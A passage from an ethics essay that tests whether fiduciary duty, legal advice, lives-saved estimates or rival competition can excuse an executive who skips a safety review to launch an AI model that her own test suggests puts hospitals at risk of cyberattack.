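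In another version, nobody threatens her, but the company's chief lawyer wrongly tells her in writing that fiduciary duty requires her to insist on March 1. If she described the situation fully and had no reason to doubt him, she isn't much to blame for believing him, and he is to blame for giving careless advice. She would be more to blame if she had asked three lawyers and kept the answer she liked, or had never mentioned the test result.

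If a real legal command would have only partly excused her, then mistakenly believing in one, however reasonably, can't excuse her any more than that. The lawyer advised her about her obligations to shareholders, not about whether the hospitals were safe, and she had read a document suggesting that they weren't.

Finally, suppose she presses for March 1 because she sincerely believes that waiting would result in more deaths. She expects skipping the review to lead to three additional deaths from cyberattacks, on average, but she also expects hospitals to use the model to find cancers earlier, which would save ten people in those six weeks. If her estimates are sound and she has no better option, she may have a real justification.

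People could still object, because the three who die are different people from the ten who live, and nobody asked the three for their consent. She could perhaps have released the model only to hospitals in March, saving the ten without giving it to criminals. She also stood to gain from the launch, so somebody else should have checked her figures. If she was wrong but had carefully sought independent advice, she would have a fairly good excuse. Her estimates wouldn't excuse her if she had made them up after choosing the launch date.

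AI executives more often say that a less careful rival will develop the technology first. This resembles what Applbaum calls the "self-defeat" argument, in which a person claims that if he holds back, someone else will do the same thing more viciously. Applbaum thinks this claim would justify a lot if true, but that it doesn't follow from the weaker claim that somebody else would act anyway. The executive would need evidence that the rival was close, that its model was more dangerous, and that launching hers would prevent the harm, since an early launch might just as easily make the rival hurry.

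Her argument that speed saves lives has nothing to do with shareholders. It would be just as good if the March launch saved seven more people than it killed but lost the company $100 million, and it would fail if the launch earned $100 million but saved nobody. She is appealing to the interests of everyone affected, so she has to count the people in the hospital, whom the fiduciary defence was supposed to let her ignore.

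### What the duty can properly do

Fiduciary duty still matters. Merton's *Fiduciary Duty and Social Responsibility* describes it as protecting shareholders against grossly incompetent decisions and conflicts of interest. Managers control enormous amounts of other people's money, and most shareholders can't watch what they do with it. If the executive had delayed the launch because she secretly owned shares in a rival lab, she would have betrayed her shareholders, even if the extra testing turned out to be useful. She would also have betrayed them by steering the testing contract to her brother's company at twice the normal price.

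The duty also gives weight to shareholders' losses. Shareholders include people saving for retirement, and $500 million is a lot of money to lose. Suppose a lab proposed six more weeks of testing that nobody expected to reveal anything, mainly so that its leaders could look responsible. The partner's executives would owe it to their shareholders to object. If a two-week test could find the same faults as a six-week one, they should ask for the shorter test. They should also plan early enough for the safety team to finish before the launch date, which would protect both the shareholders' money and the hospital's patients.
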